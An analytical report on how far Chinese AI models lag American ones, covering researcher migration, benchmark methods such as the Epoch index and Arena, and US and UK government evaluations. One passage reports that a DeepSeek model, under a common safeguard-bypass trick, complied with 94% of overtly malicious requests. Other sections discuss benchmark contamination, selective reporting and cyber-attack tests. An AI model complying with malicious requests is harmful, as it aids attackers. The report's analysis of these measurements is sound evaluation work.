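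Returning looks more common in The Economist's figures. The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who were back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. But Sheehan and Zhuang followed only researchers who were already in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's figure also includes recent graduates, people who studied in other countries and people who went home as soon as they finished. The most likely explanation is that established researchers have mostly stayed and younger ones are more willing to return.

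Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017. Interface found that the share of American AI workers who trained in China fell from 10.6% in April 2024 to 7.7% in September 2025. Some of that fall may only reflect growth in other groups, as the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%.

Visa restrictions and suspicion of Chinese researchers have made the United States less attractive, and China now offers good jobs. The Qiming Plan, a Chinese recruitment scheme, pays more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year and provides research grants and help with housing.

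The number of Chinese-born people working in American frontier labs is hard to estimate. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 recruits Meta named when it set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Those contributors included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher. The figure also leaves out Chinese-born people who earned all their degrees outside China.

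Several well-known researchers have recently left American labs for China:

- Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made Yao its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.
- Cao Liangliang, a director at Google DeepMind, joined Hong Kong Polytechnic University, as Huang (2026), in *Google DeepMind director Cao Liangliang makes a boomerang return to Hong Kong*, reported in July.
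- Yonglong Tian, also formerly of OpenAI, now runs Tencent's work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).
- Ruochen Wang left OpenAI and returned to China in November 2026. Wang's next employer was not yet known.

Some unhappy researchers move to another Western lab instead of going home. A different researcher called Yao Shunyu, for example, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a security threat.

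Some researchers have moved the other way, from China to the United States. Kaiming He helped invent ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train, at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. He now has a tenured post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

News reports probably exaggerate how many researchers return to China, because they rarely cover those who stay in California. But a few returns can matter a great deal. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot in 2023.

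### Does it matter where a lab is?

People who think location matters usually say that researchers in San Francisco hear at parties or from former colleagues what other labs are trying. This is plausible but very hard to check, because lab employees sign confidentiality agreements, so those who share secrets have good reason to hide it.

Having many AI workers does not seem to be enough for a city to have a leading frontier lab. Interface counts 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants in San Francisco, 2.81 in Seattle and 2.46 in Amsterdam. Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI workers of all kinds, more than twice as many as any American city. Of these four cities, only San Francisco has a leading frontier lab.

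There is better evidence that people move between neighbouring labs. In August 2026 Barret Zoph, a former chief technology officer of the San Francisco start-up Thinking Machines, left OpenAI for Google DeepMind. Zoph's AI career began at Google, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). Even someone who takes no documents to a new employer will remember which experiments failed, which can save that employer months of work.

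California makes these moves easier by refusing to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time after they leave. English courts have traditionally enforced these clauses if they are reasonable. Senior staff in Britain also often have notice periods of several months, which an employer can make them spend at home on full pay. A model can look dated after half a year, so a delay like this sets the new employer back.

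*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers in California changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than workers elsewhere. This suggests that California law played some part, but not that it was the only cause. The study is also much older than the frontier labs. Google DeepMind has stayed at the frontier while doing much of its work under British rules. Those rules may even have helped it, because they make it harder for rivals to hire its staff.

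The case that access to investors explains where labs are based is weaker. Most American venture capital for AI has gone to the Bay Area, but that is partly because the labs were already there. Labs elsewhere have also found funding. Google pays for DeepMind, a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, and Beijing-based Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025.

Chinese labs have come close to the frontier with little presence in San Francisco or London, which is the strongest evidence against the importance of those cities. In January, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cited an estimate that Chinese models had lagged American ones by seven months on average. Moonshot has come closer since then.

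Researchers can study published papers and open-weight models from anywhere, and they can also do distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, from anywhere. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* (Knight) found that 106 Chinese papers at the 2025 conference featured Llama, Meta's open-weight model. It also found that 141 papers, about 3% of the total, were joint work between American and Chinese labs.

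*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) looked at the institutions behind every accepted NeurIPS paper and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. A lab in Beijing can hire from the universities and rival labs around it. The success of Chinese labs shows that a lab can succeed outside San Francisco and London, but it may still need to be somewhere with many skilled people.

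A lab far from its competitors can also catch up more easily than it can lead. It can learn what they have already finished from papers and open weights, and what they are trying now from gossip and new recruits. If this early information matters, labs outside San Francisco should tend to be a few months behind, as the Chinese labs are. But a shortage of advanced chips would have the same result, and nobody has separated the two effects.

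## Public benchmarks and leaderboards

Benchmark scores are the most direct public evidence of how close Chinese models are to American ones, but the measured gap for the same model can vary widely between tests. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was about six weeks behind the best US model on one popular index and about five months behind on another. The two indexes contain different tests and combine them in different ways.

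### How Epoch AI calculates the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI calculates it using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. A plain average would be unfair because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

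A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how this works for AI. Each model has one unknown, its capability (C). Each benchmark has two: its difficulty (D), which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope (a), which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

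A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best predict all the known scores at once.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 10 near the top. The ECI corrects for this, unlike an average of raw scores.

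Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a scale with no natural zero, and the other scores follow from those two. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by finding when the leading US model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that set a new ECI record in those years was American.

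### A worked example

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025. The table compares it with three US models that set records earlier that year, based on the scores used to calculate the seven-month average.

| Model | Released | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 | 141.8–146.1 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
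| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |

Qwen3 is 1.5 points below o3, just outside the one-point tolerance. The newest US record-holder it matched is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was four months old. This agrees with the published minimum, which implies that Epoch AI measures the gap from the matched model's release. Measuring from the release of o3, when US labs moved ahead again, would give a little over three months.

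The error ranges make the lag much less certain. If the errors in the scores were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that Qwen3 was really better than o3, and about a one in six chance that it was better than Grok 4, which was only 16 days old. At the bottom of Qwen3's range, the newest model it would match is OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which would make the lag about seven months. This one comparison is consistent with a lag of anywhere from two weeks to seven months. An average over many models and hundreds of days is more reliable because some of the errors cancel out.

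Scores also change as new test results come in. Epoch AI first scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.1 and reported that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. By September 2026 it had raised Kimi K2 Thinking to 146.1 and o3 to 147.1. These scores are just within a point of each other, so under the same rule a Chinese model had matched o3 in November 2025.

### The lag during 2026

Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 allow the same calculation for most of this year. Each row shows a Chinese model that matched a newer US record-holder than any earlier Chinese model had.

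| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | ECI | US model it matched | Lag at release | Lag just before the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 7.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
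| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 months | 6.8 months (on 1 September) |

The lag averaged about seven months from 1 January to 1 September 2026, the same as in the three years before, or about six months if counted from when US labs moved ahead again. Chinese labs kept pace with American ones for most of 2026 but gained little on them. The lag at release shrank from 7.6 months to 5.3, but four releases are too few to establish a trend.

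Kimi K3's own error range, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of 4.4 to 7.1 months at release. Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, a gap equal to about four and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. All these figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Arena and the 2.7% gap

Stanford's AI Index made the best-known claim that China has caught up, saying in April 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed", as China Daily reported. The Index relied on Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 in March and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

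Arena's ratings work like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 39-point American lead was small but real. It means voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% figure means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8.4%, and if it added 1,000, the gap would become 1.6%. Neither change would affect the voters' predicted choices.

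Chinese models' win rate against Western ones has still risen a lot since 2023, but they made most of that progress before 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. That gap implies that voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is about six points, or a 51% win rate for o1, so the gap was smaller then than in March 2026.

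On the ECI, by contrast, the best Chinese model in mid-March was seven to nine months behind, depending on the starting date used. Part of the difference from Arena may be that Epoch AI's list does not include Dola-Seed. Probably more important, many Arena requests are fairly easy. If two models both write a good email, people will vote on style, and the votes will barely reflect even a big difference in the models' ability to do research mathematics.

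### Kimi K3's results in July

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The three US models were 49, 7 and 37 days old at the time, respectively. Taken at face value, the results put Kimi K3 ahead of Opus 4.8, about level with Sol and behind Fable.

Outside testers soon had their own results:

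- Arena's text ranking had Kimi K3 above the standard version of Opus 4.8 and tied with Sol, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported within hours of the launch, warning that early results might overstate how well the model did real work.
- In Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, Kimi K3 came first with 1,679 points. Fable 5 had 1,631 and Sol 1,618. The Decoder noted that no Chinese model had led this ranking before.
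- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored 57 and came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026).
- On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

Kimi K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points in the front-end comparison, which means that voters preferred it about 57% of the time. That was a slightly bigger advantage than Opus 4.6 had over Dola-Seed in March. But on FrontierMath, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot was therefore more than half a year behind in mathematics despite leading in front-end work, and any overall figure depends on how much each skill counts.

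Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes the results, chooses the weights in its index by hand. In the version it used shortly before Kimi K3 came out, office work, customer service and programming tasks made up 58% of the index. Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so its lag on this index was 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary ECI score, and Epoch AI's later score for Kimi K3 gives the same range.

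scaling01 considers the ECI the better measure of general ability and the Artificial Analysis index closer to a measure of everyday usefulness. This seems right, but it does not make the shorter lag wrong, because a company that wants a model to fill in spreadsheets may reasonably care more about everyday usefulness than research mathematics.

### From September to December

Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the US lead over China fell from 6% in June to a record low of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The measure is based on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks with a maximum score of 100. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to iFeng's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). DeepSeek ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst responsible, cautioned that such rankings change.

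A percentage is more meaningful for LiveBench than for Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means getting everything wrong. But the top models scored so high that even a perfect score would have put the leader only 19 points ahead of DeepSeek. The percentage gap is larger when counting the points each model lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more.

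Artificial Analysis replaced its index on 27 October, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the old version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new one, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had been close on LiveBench a few weeks earlier, scored 32 (Yang, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

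The gap then widened again on the same version of the test. By 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In about six weeks, the best US score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, while MiniMax-M4 was 12th and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 13th. In January, Kimi K2.5 had been fifth in the world, 4 points behind the leader.

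| Date in 2026 | Test | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Arena, text | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 |
| 1 September | ECI | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Early October | LiveBench | 83.4 | 81.1 | 2.3 |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis, new version | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 8 December | Artificial Analysis, new version | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The tests measure gaps in different units, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Those rows are good evidence that US labs pulled further ahead in November, but they do not show by how many months, because that would require scores for older US models on the new version. US labs had also just finished a round of major launches, and a strong Chinese release in January could close part of the gap.

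Chinese models also seem to have lost some of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. In June, an earlier Z.ai model cost about $0.46 per task on an older, easier version of the index.

### Did Chinese labs train for the tests?

The most common objection to Chinese labs' benchmark scores is that the models were trained for the tests. In the worst case, the training data includes the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. A milder and probably more common practice is to train a model intensively on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain. This breaks no rules and may make the model more useful, but its score will exaggerate how well it does other work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice.

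Held-out benchmarks, whose questions or answers are not public, are the best check. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. The new Artificial Analysis index fits this explanation. Private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of it, up from 45% in the old one, and the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 when the company switched to it.

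But the new index is also harder, and a harder test can widen a gap even if no model has trained on the questions. On the invented benchmark from earlier, with a difficulty of 150, two models with capabilities of 165 and 160 would score 95% and 88%, a gap of 7 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 162 and the same slope, the same models would score 65% and 40%, a gap of 25 points. Artificial Analysis changed the privacy, difficulty and subjects of its tests together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the jump from 3 to 12.

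Some individual test results count against the idea that Chinese models collapse on private questions. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private programming tasks, and a model succeeds only if it makes a change that the software's maintainers would accept. Yang reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28.0% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was far ahead with 46%, but a model that had merely memorised public questions would not have tied with one of Google's best. DeepSeek did much worse on a test of independent scientific research, scoring 13% to GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Weakness at long, complicated research tasks explains these mixed results at least as well as memorisation.

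Apart from the suspicious timing, little suggests that Artificial Analysis, an American company, changed its index because a Chinese model had got too close. In early September, seven weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the company said it had been building the new version for months and had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major launches. It had already begun to give private tests more weight.

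US labs also train for popular benchmarks, so the practice makes the gap look smaller than it is only if Chinese labs do it more. The evidence suggests that they do, though nobody has measured by how much. Private tests are also imperfect, because outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes or bias towards one company's models.

### Choosing benchmarks and wearing them out

A developer can also make its model look better without any special training, by choosing which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 were vision tests or agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps. scaling01 points out that none covered very long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or demanding mathematics. The lack of demanding mathematics was significant, given how Kimi K3 later did on FrontierMath.

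Moonshot did publish many unfavourable results. Its model, Kimi K3, failed to beat Fable 5 on 23 of the 35 tests, and a company seeking only flattering comparisons could have left out most of those. Outside tests also supported Moonshot's claims about coding. US companies also choose which results to announce, so a launch post from either country is weak evidence unless someone else has run the tests.

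Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was once among the hardest tests available. By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored 89% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Artificial Analysis removed the test from its index in September because it no longer separated the best models. Studies that use the same tests for several years will therefore tend to find that the gap between Chinese and Western models is closing.

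The ECI reduces this problem because a benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum has little effect on their relative scores. But it can only combine existing tests, and it includes contaminated scores. Its single scale also hides differences between subjects, such as Kimi K3's strength in web design and weakness in mathematics.

### Language and use

Defenders of Chinese models also argue that the leading indexes test the wrong things. The Artificial Analysis index is mainly in English and mostly text. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can be better than foreign ones at tasks in Chinese. An English-language index does not measure this. But Yu also named demanding reasoning and tool use as weaknesses, and these are close to what the new version of the index emphasises. Huxiu adds that Chinese companies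 still lead in generating video, running small models on phones and using AI in industry.

Developers' choices are another kind of evidence. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. This shows that the models are good enough for a lot of real work, but it is poor evidence that they match the best American ones, because price strongly affects which models developers use. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in wanting to switch between models, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

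### Open-weight and Chinese are different categories

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models separately from the one between China and the United States. It estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average score gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

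The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate would make the lag six months. Patchy testing can also make an open model look closer to the frontier, because the less certain its score is, the more easily it reaches the 5% threshold.

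Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag of open models at three months, for a period running from the start of 2023 to October 2025. Its estimate for Chinese models over almost the same period was seven months. Different rules for deciding when two models are equal probably explain some of the difference, and the best open model was also not always Chinese. In July 2024 it was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 129.0 on the ECI. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scores 125.3.

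The best Chinese model is sometimes closed. Alibaba sells access to some of its strongest models without publishing their weights. One of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus, held the Chinese record for a week from 31 March 2026. On the day it came out, Chinese models were less than six months behind by the method in the table above, but open-weight models were nearly ten months behind.

If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between open and closed models would almost disappear, but Chinese labs' own models would be as far behind as before.

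## Government tests of Chinese models

Two government agencies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), regularly test Chinese models. Their 2026 estimates of how far these models lag behind Western ones ranged from four months to about eight. The agencies use some held-out questions and describe their methods in enough detail to explain much of the difference between the estimates.

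CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI, but it issued the assessments below under the old name.

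### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI uses item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but in a simpler form. It rates the difficulty of each question or task instead of each whole benchmark, and it leaves out the slope. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same function as in Epoch AI's formula. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks for its May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

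CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. For a gap of d points:

ratio of the odds = 10^(d/400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^1.15). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

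Outside mathematics, the two models' scores on individual tests differ by less than this, at most about fivefold in odds, probably because each test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 1%, 50% and 99% chance of solving three tasks, an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 12%, 93% and nearly 100%, an average of 69%. Both models almost always solve the easy task and usually fail the hard one, so their average scores differ by much less than 14 times in odds.

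CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each domain equal weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Mathematics had three benchmarks and abstract reasoning had only one, ARC-AGI-2. If only these nine benchmarks counted towards V4's score, ARC-AGI-2 counted three times as much as each mathematics benchmark. V4 was close to the best US models in mathematics and far behind them in abstract reasoning, so weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably have raised its score.

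Agentic tests also need a limit on effort, because a model can keep trying for as long as someone pays. CAISI set the limit in weighted tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Tokens that a model writes count in full, and those it reads count for much less. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for two of the tests and 500,000 for a third. All the models also used the same simple agent software, which lets a model run commands and see the results. These rules stop testers from giving one model more help than another, but a model that works slowly and writes a lot may run out of budget on tasks it could have finished.

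CAISI chose its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not drop tests on which a Chinese model did well. The suite was not necessarily neutral, though, because CAISI could have predicted roughly how any mix of tests would turn out. Its 2025 results had already shown that Chinese models were weakest at cyber and software tasks.

V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 would score about 800, as V4 did, then the best US score rose by about 54 points a month between those releases, and 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The margin covers only chance variation on the tasks CAISI used. Choosing different tests could easily change the estimate of V4's lag by months.

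### The assessments since 2025

| Published | Chinese model | Subjects | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | General | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | General | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About eight months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | Level with GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber |
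| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Cyber | Better than GLM-5.2, far behind the best US models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | The best open-weight model at cyber tasks |

In the first assessment, NIST reported that the best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, but it did not express the gap in months. Much of the assessment was about security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. That matters to a company choosing a model, but it is not evidence of how long DeepSeek would need to match GPT-5.

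CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. Its results varied greatly by subject. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%.

The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro was the first that CAISI expressed in months. CAISI drew trend lines through each country's record-setting models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited the chart as evidence that the gap was widening. The article contrasted this with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. The two charts use different units, so both may be right. CAISI's text describes a US lead of roughly eight months, and a steady lag in months produces a growing gap in scores whenever progress speeds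 up.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after V4 Pro came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

The overall lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six, but outside cyber GLM-5.2 scored about the same as V4. It scored 75% to V4's 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 42% to V4's 44% on PortBench, a private programming test. Both differences are within the margin of error. CAISI had also changed its tests, and the 15 benchmarks in the July calculation did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore have come from the change of tests rather than from better Chinese models.

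### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two agencies tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its launch, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

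The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models had finished it in six and seven.

The joint assessment did not give a lag in months, but CAISI's earlier ExploitBench results suggest a rough minimum of nearly three months, because Kimi K3 had not matched the 40.7% scored by GPT-5.5, a model from April. On Arena's leaderboard, however, Kimi K3 had tied with a model that was a week old.

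### GLM-5.3 and exploit development

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that it scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI's September assessment concluded that no open-weight model was more capable at cyber tasks (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

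CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score equivalent to about 61%. In July it had given a score of 57.2% to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The scores are not strictly comparable, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 and does not say it did the same for Mythos Preview. Still, on this one skill, Z.ai seems to have come close to a model that was only about four months old.

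The result may not extend to longer work. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

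### Public and held-out scores for DeepSeek V4

The V4 assessment is the clearest official evidence that Chinese models do worse on held-out tests. V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but it looked more like GPT-5 on CAISI's suite.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
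|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held-out | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |

V4 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private software test. It is fairer to compare PortBench with SWE-Bench Verified, because both test software skills. V4 was only 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public and one of the best-known programming tests. One would expect this smaller gap if DeepSeek had trained heavily for that test.

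However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also does well on SWE-Bench Verified and badly on PortBench, with almost the same scores as V4. Either OpenAI trained its small model for public tests about as heavily as DeepSeek trained V4, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another programming language, while each SWE-Bench problem requires a fix to an existing program.

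CTF-Archive-Diamond also counts against a simple explanation based on leaked questions. Its questions are public, yet V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points, more than on either held-out test. CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of the questions, so it is less certain than the others. V4 did worst on difficult tests where the best score was well below the maximum, whether or not the questions were public.

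The held-out scores still show that the gap in May was much larger than GPQA-Diamond suggested, but they are weaker evidence that DeepSeek gamed the public tests.

### UK AISI's four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The agency had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

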